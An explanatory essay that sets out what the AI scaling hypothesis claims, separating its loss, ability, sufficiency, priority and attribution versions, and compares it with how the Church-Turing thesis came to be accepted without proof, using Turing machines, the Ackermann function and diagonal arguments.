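# What sort of claim the scaling hypothesis is and how evidence could settle it

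## What scaling means and what the Church-Turing thesis says

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that making AI systems larger, and training them on more data with more computing power, is enough to reach or exceed human-level intelligence. It drew wide notice after 2020, when OpenAI announced a language model more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor. The Church-Turing thesis is a claim from mathematical logic that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing advanced independently in the mid-1930s. It says that a very simple kind of machine can work out anything a person can work out by following fixed rules. Most computer scientists came to accept the thesis without an agreed proof. The debate over scaling is loosely similar, in that many participants find the hypothesis convincing but have no agreed way to settle it.

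### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (Real models work with fragments of words, but the difference doesn't matter here.) The program is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection has a strength, and these strengths are the model's parameters, or weights. GPT-3, the OpenAI model of 2020, had 175 billion of them. A training algorithm, rather than an engineer, sets the weights by adjusting them when the model makes mistakes, so that later predictions are slightly better.

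Most of this adjusting happens in a first stage, pretraining. Developers gather text from across the internet, filter it, remove duplicates, and then have the model predict the next word in an enormous number of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, says this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. It rises with the number of parameters and the amount of text, because every word has to pass through the network. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) puts the compute for GPT-3 at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3 × 10²³ operations. A machine doing a million billion operations a second would need ten years to perform them.

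Developers track progress with a single number, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text that it did not train on. Chang, in *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, writes it as

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_{<i})$$

Here $N$ is the number of words in the test text, and $p(w_i \mid w_{<i})$ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, given the words before it. A word adds almost nothing to the sum when this probability is close to 1 and a lot when it is close to 0.

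Suppose the test text is "The ice began to melt", and the model predicts the last three words. Early in training, it gives "began" a probability of 1/16, "to" 1/2 and "melt" 1/16. With base-2 logarithms, the losses on those words are 4, 1 and 4, which average to 3. Later in training, it gives "began" 1/8, "to" 1/2 and "melt" 1/4. The losses on the words are then 3, 1 and 2, and the average falls to 2. A loss of 3 is equivalent to picking among eight equally likely words, and a loss of 2 to picking among four. The loss fell most on "melt". Learning about ice helps a model predict that word, but so does merely learning that "ice" and "melt" often appear together, and the loss is the same either way.

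Hestness and colleagues in 2017, and Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, found that a model's loss falls as a power law in the amount of data, the number of parameters and the compute, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025). In a simple power law, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same percentage, so each further cut of that size takes ten times as much compute as the last. Researchers call a fitted formula of this kind a scaling law.

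After pretraining, a model is good at continuing text but not especially useful, so developers train it further. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer and the training process rewards or penalises it. The feedback may come from people's preferences between answers or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Developers often then add software that lets the finished model use tools, keep notes and carry out plans.

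Models also use compute when people run them, which researchers call inference compute. A "reasoning" model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and writing more steps takes more operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model that answered immediately gave "sugar cube". A reasoning model first tried "pencil" and "candle", rejected both as poor fits, and then answered "coffee bean".

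For most of the past decade, gains came largely from bigger training runs, but since January 2025, according to the same report, they have come increasingly from post-training (the further training just described) and from compute at the time of use. "Scale" can therefore mean using more compute for a bigger pretraining run, for longer reinforcement learning, or for answering each question. Evidence about one of these is not necessarily evidence about the others.

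Together, these methods have produced models that do very well on hard exams. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, solving five of the six problems under competition-like conditions. By then, leading models had also scored above 80% on a test of graduate-level science questions.

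### The scaling hypothesis in a sentence

The scaling hypothesis is that applying more parameters, data and compute to learning methods roughly like today's will be enough to produce intelligence at or above the human level.

Writers differ over what "roughly the present kind" means. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) defines the hypothesis so that growth in size, data and compute may work "in combination with architectural refinements". *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes intelligence as nothing more than "simple neural units & learning algorithms applied to diverse experiences", at a scale that was still out of reach in 2020. The name covers several distinct claims, and a person can accept some of them without accepting the rest.

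Branwen's case rested on GPT-3. OpenAI had kept an old and simple design and mainly made it bigger. He had half expected the improvement to tail off before the model reached 100 billion parameters, but it did not. He was more struck by an ability that nobody had built in. GPT-3 could often do a new task from a few examples in its input, with no further training.

He also offered a reason why next-word prediction might lead to such things. Internet text contains far more sums than a network could store individually. Early in training, memorising some of them is the easiest way to lower the loss. As the data grows, though, memorising takes up more and more room, and eventually a part of the network that does arithmetic predicts better for its size. Branwen put this forward as a suggestion about a question that researchers still debated heavily, and it is best taken as one. If it is right, it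 explains why training on a dull task could produce general abilities, but not how general they will become.

Much of the dispute is about that last point. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) divides it into two closely related questions: whether scaling will keep improving ability, and whether those gains will be enough for general intelligence. Steady gains so far can leave the second question open. The first is also less simple than it looks from outside. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), which draws on experience of training models, grants that bigger models with more compute get better, but warns against treating this as "obvious and almost trivial".

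### Calculation by rule, and the machine that does it

The Church-Turing thesis starts from familiar procedures such as addition on paper. To add 27 and 15, a child adds 7 and 5, writes down 2, carries 1, adds the carried 1 to the 2 and the 1, and writes down 4. Anyone who follows these steps correctly gets 42, even without knowing why carrying works.

A procedure like this is an algorithm, which logicians call an effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) sets four conditions for an effective method. It has a finite number of exact instructions. It gives the result in a finite number of steps if carried out without error. A human being can carry it out, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil. It requires no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that person. A function is a rule that pairs each input with one output, as addition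 pairs 27 and 15 with 42. A function is effectively calculable if some effective method gives its values.

"In principle" means that the person has as much time and paper as the job needs and never gives up, so a method counts even if it would take billions of years.

Turing wanted an exact substitute for this idea. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did routine sums for a living, and Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, began from such a person working on squared paper. He replaced the paper with a tape, one square high and as long as necessary, with one symbol to a square, and the person's state of mind with one of a finite number of states. The result is a mathematical object called a Turing machine. At each step the machine reads one square, and its state and the symbol there determine what it writes, which way it moves, and which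 state it enters next.

The six lines below, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, are a complete Turing machine for addition. It represents each number as a row of 1s, with one more 1 than the number so that zero can be written as a single 1. To add 3 and 4, it starts with four 1s, a single 0 as a divider, and five 1s.

| State | Symbol in the square | Write | Move | Next state |
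|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | right | B |
| B | 1 | 1 | right | B |
| B | 0 | 1 | right | C |
| C | 1 | 1 | left | C |
| C | 0 | 0 | right | D |
| D | 1 | 0 | right | stop |

The machine begins at the far left in state A and erases the first 1. In state B it moves right until it meets the divider and replaces it with a 1, joining the two rows. In state C it moves back to the left-hand end, and in state D it erases one more 1 and stops. After twelve steps, eight 1s are left on the tape, which stand for 7. A reader with a pencil can check this in a minute or so without thinking about addition.

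The machine is an impractical way to do arithmetic, but it is interesting because there seems to be so little it cannot compute. Turing also described a universal machine, which reads a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and then carries out that machine's computation. This is basically how a modern stored-program computer works.

The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute every effectively calculable function.

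Whatever a Turing machine computes is effectively calculable, because anyone can work through the machine's table by hand, as with the six lines above. The thesis is the converse, which is harder to establish because it covers every rule-following method that anyone has devised or ever will devise.

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann called for a method that would decide, for any formula of a basic system of logic, whether the formula is provable. Turing showed that no Turing machine can do this. His result covers only one kind of imaginary machine, but together with the Church-Turing thesis it implies that no such method exists.

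### Why anyone would compare them

The Church-Turing thesis relates an informal idea, calculability, to an exact one, the Turing machine. The scaling hypothesis also starts from an informal idea, intelligence, and relates it to quantities that developers can count or measure: parameters, data, compute and loss.

The Church-Turing thesis can't be proved mathematically because a proof needs precise notions, and the notion of an effective method is informal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the four conditions for an effective method leave the crucial one, that the work must demand no insight, unexplained. Turing acknowledged that all the arguments he could give that his machines capture calculation were "bound to be, fundamentally, appeals to intuition".

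Intelligence is even less well defined. In an exchange on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, one participant complained that no logician has set out a model of what general intelligence would consist of. He found most accounts of it circular, since "smarter than humans in every way" leaves "smarter" undefined. His criticism of the definitions seems fair, but it hardly shows that the word "intelligence" is meaningless. Logicians before 1936 could have made much the same complaint about "calculable".

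If the scaling hypothesis can't be proved, developers might still test it by building a larger model and seeing what it does. Turing had no real counterpart to this kind of test. But someone still has to decide which results would count as intelligence, and that can't be decided by experiment. So perhaps people first have to agree on a definition and then measure models against it. Church did something similar when he offered his account of calculability as a definition. The logician Emil Post objected at once. He thought that Church's account was a "working hypothesis", and that presenting it as a definition "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". The same objection applies to settling the scaling question by defining intelligence as a high score on some chosen set of tests.

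## The different claims that go by the name scaling hypothesis

Post wanted people to treat Church's account as a working hypothesis and keep verifying it. To do the same with the scaling hypothesis, people have to know which statement they are verifying, and at least five statements go by that name. One of them mentions a recipe, which here means everything about how developers make a model except its size: the architecture, the kind of data, the training method and the tools.

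| Name | Wording | Logical form |
|---|---|---|
| Loss claim | Loss keeps falling along a predictable curve as scale grows. | For all scales in a range |
| Ability claim | Lower loss brings new and more general abilities. | For every large enough fall in loss, there is a new ability |
| Sufficiency claim | Some known recipe, at a scale people can afford, reaches a stated level of intelligence. | There is a recipe and a scale that work for all tasks in a set |
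| Priority claim | General methods given more compute beat methods built on human knowledge of the task. | For all fields, or nearly all, a comparison in the long run |
| Attribution claim | Most past progress in AI came from scale and not from new methods. | A statement about the size of a cause |

### Loss and ability

The loss claim is that, at every scale in some range, a larger model built by the same recipe will have a loss close to the curve fitted to smaller ones. Branwen asserted this in *The Scaling Hypothesis* because GPT-3's loss was close to the value extrapolated from far smaller models. He then extended the curve to a hypothetical model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute, and estimated that the loss would fall from about 1.73 to about 1.24. He wrote that he didn't know what that model would be able to do, and that he knew of nobody who did.

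A rule about every scale can be refuted by a failure at any one of them. If a competent team trained a much larger model and its loss came out well above the curve, the rule would be false, at least for that training recipe. Even a hundred models on the curve would not prove that the next one will fall on it.

Even if the loss claim is true, it implies less improvement than its graphs suggest. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that the usual plots have logarithmic axes, cropped so that the line runs from corner to opposite corner. Loss seems to fall steadily to very low levels, but the line's slope depends on the cropping, and the diminishing returns of a power law aren't visible.

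The ability claim is that a model can do new things as its loss falls. Branwen calls this "the blessings of scale". A problem that is hopeless for a small network may become straightforward once the network and its data are large enough, though nobody designed the network to solve it. Stated this loosely, the claim is hard to refute because the new ability is left unspecified. Someone who tests a model and finds nothing new may have prompted it badly. Branwen himself notes that a model's output can show that it knows something but not that it doesn't.

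The claim is much riskier when its defender names abilities in advance, as Branwen did in 2022 in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. He predicted that the largest image models would no longer be fooled by adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. He also predicted that models that train continuously would naturally develop the ability to keep learning indefinitely. In later notes, he marks the first prediction "not yet proven" and describes the second as well supported by research but not yet in practical use.

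Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes a narrower version of the ability claim in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He writes that researchers can use loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that this loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. So a low pretraining loss isn't enough to tell how good the finished model will be.

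Public statements often treat the two claims as one. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes the scaling laws as predicting "an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities" with more computing power, and links to the 2020 work by Kaplan and colleagues. That work fitted curves to loss. A prediction about cognitive capabilities also needs the ability claim, and a power law for loss doesn't imply that abilities grow exponentially.

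### Sufficiency

When people argue about whether scaling will "work", they usually have the sufficiency claim in mind. Spelled out, it says that there is a recipe and an affordable scale at which the resulting model does every task in a stated set. In symbols:

$$\exists r \in R \;\; \exists s \le S \;\; \forall t \in T : \; M(r,s) \text{ does } t$$

Here $\exists$ means "there is" and $\forall$ means "for all". $R$ is the set of recipes that count as known, $S$ is the largest scale that people can afford, $T$ is the set of tasks, and $M(r,s)$ is the model that recipe $r$ produces at scale $s$.

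Writers usually leave $R$, $S$ and $T$ open. In *Will scaling work?*, for example, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2023) left the recipe $R$ open by arguing about "LLMs++", meaning large language models plus whatever improvements the "++" covers. Joar Skalse's *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, a post from ChatGPT's early months, covers any view on which developers mostly scale up existing methods, "even if some extra thing would be needed". One commenter objected that the leading companies had already moved on from pure scaling, since ChatGPT's advance over GPT-3 came from carefully chosen training data and not from size. Skalse replied that he still counted ChatGPT as a big model with comparatively minor things added, and the commenter answered that those minor things had produced huge gains. Neither was wrong about the facts. They disagreed about what belongs in $R$, which no experiment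 on ChatGPT could have settled.

In a footnote to his 2020 essay, Branwen came close to giving a bound on the scale. He guessed that GPT-3's error in predicting text was about twice a person's, and extended the curve until the error halved. That took about 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, or roughly 7 × 10²⁹ operations. At the fastest growth rate then being cited, a training run would reach that size in 2027. He called the extrapolation irresponsible and thought the result was a good reason to doubt that compute would keep growing that fast.

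A single case can verify a claim that begins "there is" or refute one that begins "for all". The claim that a certain Turing machine eventually stops is of the first kind, because it means that there is a step at which the machine stops. For the six-line adding machine, twelve steps were enough to verify this. If some other machine is still running after a billion steps, the claim that it eventually stops is not refuted, because it may stop at the next step. The claim that a machine never stops is about all steps, so one halt refutes it, but we can't prove it by watching the machine run, however long we watch.

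With $R$ and $S$ open, no number of failures refutes the sufficiency claim. Each disappointing model is one recipe at one scale, and a defender can always say that a better recipe or a bigger run would have succeeded. One success would verify the claim, but a successful model has to do every task in $T$, which is itself a "for all" claim. If $T$ is everything a person can do by thinking, no finite set of exams covers it, and a sceptic can always come up with another task. So when $R$, $S$ and $T$ are all open, evidence can't force either side to concede.

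Setting bounds on the claim changes this. Suppose $R$ is a single published recipe, $S$ is 10²⁸ operations, and $T$ is a list of 500 tasks with an agreed pass mark. If a model within that limit passes all 500 tasks, the claim is true. If the model at the limit fails, the claim is false, provided that no smaller model would have done better. But the bounded claim covers only those 500 tasks, and someone can still deny that passing them amounts to intelligence.

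In his June 2026 essay, Amodei writes that if the scaling laws continue "for only a year or two longer", the likely result is what he calls Powerful AI, or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The time limit makes this version easier to refute than most, but the "if" makes it somewhat harder, because if no such system exists by the middle of 2028, he could reply that the scaling laws had stopped. And since he takes those laws to be about cognitive capabilities, the condition already contains much of the conclusion.

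### Priority

The best-known statement of the priority claim is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued from a pattern in the history of AI. Researchers build their own knowledge of a task into a program, which helps at first and is satisfying to them, but progress later levels off. Eventually a rival approach that relies on more computation overtakes theirs.

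Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. The amount available hardly changes during one research project, so adding human knowledge looks like the only way to improve. Far more computation becomes available over a slightly longer period, and the methods that can use it overtake those that rely on human knowledge. He named two such methods: search, in which a program works through possible moves or solutions, and learning.

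His examples come from four fields. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs. About twenty years later, search and learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods won a competition in the 1970s against programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers abandoned hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes for neural networks.

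The pattern is real, though Sutton picked the fields, and the vision networks kept some built-in structure (he mentions convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image). The claim is also about the long run and has no deadline, so a field where expert knowledge still leads isn't a counterexample. And it only compares two ways of working; it doesn't predict how far the better one will get. Search beat human knowledge at chess, but nobody took that as evidence that a big enough chess program would gain abilities outside chess.

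Amodei wrote down his "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis in 2017 and holds that it is basically the same as Sutton's. He restated it to Patel in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. On this view clever new techniques don't matter much, and only about seven things do: the amount of compute, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that can go on scaling, and two technical matters that keep the arithmetic stable during training. He said that since 2017 reinforcement learning has come to show the same pattern as pretraining, with scores on mathematics contests and a wide variety of other tasks rising in proportion to the logarithm of training time. Other companies have published such curves for contests. But as Patel pointed out, there is no publicly known scaling law for reinforcement learning, so outsiders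 mostly have to take the broader result on trust.

Several of the seven items, including the breadth of the data and the choice of objective, are parts of the training recipe rather than quantities. Amodei's own example suggests that they matter a lot. GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. Models started to generalise with GPT-2, which learned from a wide range of web pages. So the hypothesis is closer to a claim that the list of things that matter is short than to a claim that size alone is enough. The list is also general enough that the industry's turn to reinforcement learning didn't contradict it.

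Amodei also holds a version of the sufficiency claim. He thinks there is a 90% chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data centre" within ten years. Apart from wars and similar upheavals, his doubts are about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

Sutton, however, is unpersuaded by language models. Patel, who had interviewed him, paraphrased his objection as being that a system with the true core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and compute, and specially built practice environments, to learn to use Excel. He cautioned that Sutton might not put it this way. If that objection is right, the industry is scaling the wrong thing. Amodei granted that it is puzzling that models train on trillions of words, more than any person sees. He guessed that this doesn't matter, because pretraining may do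 part of what evolution did for people. Whoever is right, Sutton's position is consistent, because he can believe that general methods win in the long run and still deny that today's recipe is the general method that will reach human-level intelligence.

### Attribution

The attribution claim is about what caused past progress. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen wrote that deep learning had improved massively, and that this was "almost entirely due to hardware and making better use of hardware". A better algorithm is one way of making better use of hardware, so someone who credits new methods with most of the progress could almost agree with him.

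This claim is about how much of an effect one cause produced, so it is neither a "there is" nor a "for all" claim. To test it, researchers have to estimate what would have happened otherwise, for instance if they had run the methods of 2012 on today's computers. They also have to decide what counts as scale, which is getting harder. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reports that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. If a large model produces a better training method, it isn't obvious whether to credit scale or the method.

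A true attribution claim would not establish sufficiency either. Scaling could have produced most of the progress so far and still fail to reach human level. Alternatively, new methods may have produced most of the progress, and the resulting systems may now need only more compute to reach human level.

### "Strong" and "weak"

Branwen's strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have found an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the data. His weak scaling hypothesis, which was his reading of what DeepMind believed in 2020, is that researchers have to invent the right algorithms for general intelligence piece by piece, in effect reproducing the parts of a mammal's brain. Each piece would be very large and would improve with scale.

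The strong and weak versions of the scaling hypothesis conflict, because the inventions required under the weak version are unnecessary under the strong one. The weak version therefore doesn't follow from the strong one, even though a weaker claim normally follows from a stronger one.

Other authors use "strong" and "weak" differently. Skalse's "strong scaling" allows some architectural changes and minor additions, so it is looser than Branwen's. When Amodei told Patel that he could make a stronger or a weaker claim, the two differed mainly in how soon powerful AI would arrive and how sure he was of it. A statement that the evidence supports "only weak scaling" therefore means very little unless its author says which version they mean.

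### Branwen's argument from prediction

Branwen's case for the strong version rests partly on an argument about what a model must learn to predict text. He describes a model learning to predict one character at a time, with its loss measured in bits per character. His numbers are rough and based on watching small networks train. The loss starts at 8, before the model has learned anything. It falls to about 5 as the model learns that "e" is more common than "z" and that spaces come every few letters. Learning spelling and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4. The model then learns which words tend to appear together, so that "Jefferson" makes "Washington" more likely, and the loss drops below 3. At about 2, its sentences start to make sense.

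From there the gains are tiny. Branwen's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that has learned nothing about names and pronouns would give "he" and "she" equal probability, which adds one bit of loss, or about 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. Any reader would notice the wrong pronoun, but it barely affects the loss. Larger errors, such as describing someone as alive and ten sentences later as dead, add even less, which Branwen estimates at below a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

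The estimate he uses for people is about 0.7 bits per character. He argues that the gap between model and person must consist of everything the model still gets wrong, including logic, cause and effect, people's motives, and whether ice cream melts in a freezer. A model that closed the gap on every possible text would have to get all of these right, and he asks how anyone could then say that it doesn't understand.

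This is a good argument that if a model could predict as well as a person in every context, it could do any job that consists of writing text. It doesn't show that training will ever produce such a model, and Branwen knew that. He called the reasoning "logically impeccable" but said that it had never convinced him, because it felt like a magic trick. Plenty of algorithms can solve any problem in theory, given a computer bigger than the universe. The amount of text needed may not exist, the architecture may have a basic flaw that makes performance level off early, or training may keep adding facts that each lower the loss a little, without the model ever learning to reason.

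GPT-3 changed his mind. It counts against some of these doubts, since the curve hadn't flattened and new abilities had appeared. But he estimated that GPT-3 still had about twice the error of a person. He thought the last bits take the most intelligence, and GPT-3 couldn't show whether scaling would reach them.

### Skalse's objections and the replies

Skalse collected as many sceptical arguments as he could, without endorsing them all, and began by setting out the case for scaling. Its first premise is that next-word prediction is "AI-complete", meaning that a full solution to it would also solve every other problem in AI. Its second is that language models get smoothly better at next-word prediction as they grow, approaching a level that is at least human. The conclusion is that scaling will eventually produce general intelligence.

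He immediately saw a problem with this, because GPT-1 was already more accurate than people at guessing the next word but was nowhere near human intelligence. This seems to conflict with Branwen's estimate that GPT-3, a far stronger model, had twice a person's error. However, the measures differ, and Branwen admitted that figures for people were patchy and hard to compare, so "human level" doesn't yet seem to be a reliable reference point on the loss scale. One commenter added that exact wording may be the wrong thing to measure, since people care more about whether a text makes sense and is true.

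The argument can be repaired by assuming that models will go far beyond human accuracy, to a level that is enough for general intelligence. Skalse responds with the example of a lookup table, a program that stores all its training text and, for any passage it has seen before, gives the most common next word. With enough text and memory, it will eventually predict as well as anyone likes, so it satisfies the premises as well as a neural network does, but nobody could build general intelligence this way. The argument also needs the premise that language models will reach the required accuracy with a practical amount of data and compute, which is the bound $S$ in the sufficiency claim. Skalse thought it unclear whether they would, and this seems to be his best point.

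He makes a similar point with a ladder. A ladder's height grows in proportion to the material used, so someone might propose to reach the moon by building a big enough one. Decision trees, an older AI method that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, reach 45% on a standard image-recognition test, and Skalse says there is no way to get them to 99%. These examples show that a trend can stop, but not that the scaling trend will.

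Other objections concern what neural networks can learn. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that thought needs parts that recombine by rule, so that anyone who can think of a blue block on a red one can also think of a red block on a blue one. Skalse doubted that ordinary training would produce such parts in a network, but was unsure how much weight to give the argument. He also suspected that GPT-3 relied heavily on memorised cases, since it could play decent chess but couldn't solve a small maze described in words. And a finished model couldn't add to its long-term memory, because further training tends to overwrite what it has learned.

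A commenter replied that most of these arguments, if they worked, would also show that people aren't intelligent. Brains are made of neurons too, and people often forget things. Skalse could presumably play chess but couldn't fold a protein, even if someone explained the rules to him. Skalse answered that a brain isn't a blank slate trained the way a network is, so it may well have abilities that a network lacks. That is possible, but the commenter still seems right that an argument that would prove something false about people deserves little weight as it stands, even if its conclusion about networks is true.

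The particular failures are now outdated examples. Commenters on the post were still debating whether ChatGPT could multiply two four-digit numbers, but by July 2025 models were solving Olympiad problems at gold-medal standard. This doesn't vindicate the view Skalse was criticising, at least not in its purest form, because developers had also changed their methods, not just the scale.

The two also argued about whether predicting text requires reasoning. The commenter held that the simplest program that predicts text full of reasoning would probably have to reason. Skalse answered that people once said the same about chess, and then search turned out to be enough. He suggested that a language model might be a huge collection of shallow rules of thumb, like a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees. Random forests also improve with more data, and he asked why hardly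 anyone expects general intelligence from a big enough one. The commenter thought a big enough random forest might work, but considered it less likely to than a neural network, partly because nobody had shown that scaling laws for random forests hold over a comparable range.

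## How the Church-Turing thesis won acceptance without a proof

The Church-Turing thesis is a "for all" claim, so a single function that people can calculate by rule but Turing machines can't would refute it. This was a real risk in the 1930s, because logicians had recently found a function that people can calculate by rule but that isn't primitive recursive. That ruled out the primitive recursive functions, another natural candidate for the set of all functions people can calculate by rule.

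### The candidate that failed

A primitive recursive definition gives a function's value at 0 and a rule for getting each later value from the one before. For multiplication, the definition is

$$x \times 0 = 0, \qquad x \times (n+1) = (x \times n) + x$$

Addition comes from repeatedly adding 1, multiplication from repeated addition, and powers from repeated multiplication. The primitive recursive functions are all those that a person can build from zero and "add 1" by using this kind of repetition and feeding the output of one function into another. All of them are calculable, since a person can start at 0 and work upwards. Thoralf Skolem showed in 1923 that they can express much of elementary number theory.

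In 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann published a proof that a certain calculable function is not primitive recursive. A later and simpler version, which usually goes by his name too, has three rules:

$$A(0,n) = n+1, \quad A(m+1,0) = A(m,1), \quad A(m+1,n+1) = A(m,\,A(m+1,n))$$

To find $A(1,1)$, for instance, the third rule gives $A(0, A(1,0))$. Since $A(1,0) = A(0,1) = 2$, the answer is $A(0,2) = 3$. Each use of a rule either lowers the first number or keeps it the same and lowers the second, so the work always comes to an end. It may take a while, though:

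| First number | Formula for the row | Value when n = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | n + 1 | 3 |
| 1 | n + 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2n + 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 2ⁿ⁺³ − 3 | 29 |
| 4 | a tower of n + 3 twos, minus 3 | a number with 19,729 digits |

Each row is primitive recursive, but higher rows need more layers of recursion, and any one primitive recursive definition has a fixed number of layers. More exactly, for every primitive recursive function $f$ there is some row $k$ such that $f(n) < A(k,n)$ for all $n$. If $A(n,n)$ were primitive recursive, there would be some $k$ such that $A(n,n) < A(k,n)$ for all $n$, and setting $n = k$ would give $A(k,k) < A(k,k)$, which is impossible.

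The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *History of the Ackermann and Péter functions* warns against textbooks that suggest Ackermann presented his function directly as a calculable counterexample. Stephen Kleene, Church's student at Princeton, gives some of the background in *Origins of Recursive Function Theory* (1981). Hilbert had used the function in 1926, in a failed attempt to prove a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets. So the primitive recursive functions were probably an obvious candidate rather than a theory that somebody had staked a reputation on.

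### The diagonal argument

Another way out of the class doesn't depend on fast growth, and it is more worrying because it seems to work against any candidate at all. Every primitive recursive function has a finite definition, so a person could list the definitions in order of length and get a list $f_1, f_2, f_3, \dots$ of all the one-input functions in the class. Now let

$$g(n) = f_n(n) + 1$$

If the list began with the functions $0$, $n+1$ and $n^2$, then $g$ would begin 1, 4, 10. Anyone can calculate $g(n)$ by finding the $n$th definition, applying it to $n$ and adding 1. But $g$ differs from $f_1$ at 1, from $f_2$ at 2, and so on, so it isn't on the list. (In a grid with one row for each function, the values that $g$ changes lie along the diagonal.)

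This argument uses hardly anything specific to primitive recursion. If every precisely specified class of functions comes with definitions that people can list, the same argument should produce a calculable function outside any class a logician proposes, including the functions that Turing machines compute.

The partial recursive functions avoid this because they don't need to have a value for every input. They come from adding one operation to primitive recursion, an open-ended search for the least number with some property. A search for the least $y$ with $y^2 = x$ finds 3 when $x$ is 9, but when $x$ is 10 it goes on for ever and the function has no value. Suppose that $p_1, p_2, p_3, \dots$ is a list of all the partial recursive functions of one input, and let $d(n) = p_n(n) + 1$. This function is partial recursive too, so it is on the list, say as $p_k$. Then

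$$d(k) = p_k(k) + 1 = d(k) + 1$$

No number satisfies this equation. All that follows is that the calculation of $d(k)$ never ends, and there is no contradiction.

If the thesis is true, no method can determine which calculations end. With such a method, we could repair $d$ by giving it the value 0 wherever the calculation of $p_n(n)$ never ends, and the repaired function would be calculable but absent from the list. Striking out the functions that sometimes lack a value doesn't help either, because it takes similar knowledge. Church (1936), in *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory*, proved a theorem of this sort about his own formalism. He assumed that a recursive function could determine which formulas reduce to a final form, built a diagonal function from it, and derived a contradiction.

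When Church proposed his thesis, Kleene "sat down to disprove it" using the diagonal argument. He quickly saw that he couldn't carry out the diagonal step by any effective method, and "became overnight a supporter". His conversion seems reasonable, since the most dangerous known objection had failed for a reason he understood, though that failure doesn't rule out a different objection.

### Agreement between definitions

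By the end of 1936 logicians had three exact definitions of calculability that looked very different. Church's came from the lambda calculus, a notation for functions in which the only real operation is substitution. The expression $\lambda x[x^2+1]$ names a function, and applying it to 3 means putting 3 in place of $x$. Church's bare system doesn't contain numbers, so formulas stand in for them. The formula for 2 is $\lambda fx.f(f(x))$, which amounts to "apply $f$ twice". A function is lambda-definable if there is a formula for it such that applying that formula to the formula for any number $n$, then substituting repeatedly, gives the formula for the function's value at $n$.

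The logician Kurt Gödel gave another definition in lectures at Princeton in 1934, building on a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand. A function is general recursive if there is a finite set of equations from which a person can, by substituting numbers for variables and equals for equals, derive exactly one value for each input. Ackermann's three rules are such a set. Turing gave the remaining definition.

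Church and Kleene proved that the lambda-definable functions and the general recursive functions are the same. Turing heard of the Princeton work as he was about to send off his own paper, and added an appendix outlining a proof that his machines compute the same functions. A machine can take a lambda formula and work through the formulas that substitution produces from it until the answer appears. Conversely, a single number can encode a machine's tape, state and position at a given moment, and each step of the machine applies a lambda-definable function that turns one such number into the next. Later definitions, such as Emil Post's in 1943 and Andrei Markov's in 1951, picked out the same functions.

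Church thought that the agreement of "two such widely different" definitions strengthened his case. There is good reason to agree with him, because if the definitions were somewhat arbitrary simplifications, they would probably leave out different functions. Gödel remarked in 1946 that calculability was unusual in this respect, because logicians had been able to define provability only relative to a particular formal language.

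The logician Georg Kreisel was unimpressed by the agreement among definitions and asked "what excludes the case of a systematic error?" An equivalence proof shows that the definitions are all right or all wrong, but not which. Kleene mentions several variations on primitive recursion, the failed candidate, that turned out to reduce to primitive recursion itself. Those definitions agreed too, but the class of functions they defined was too small to include every computable function.

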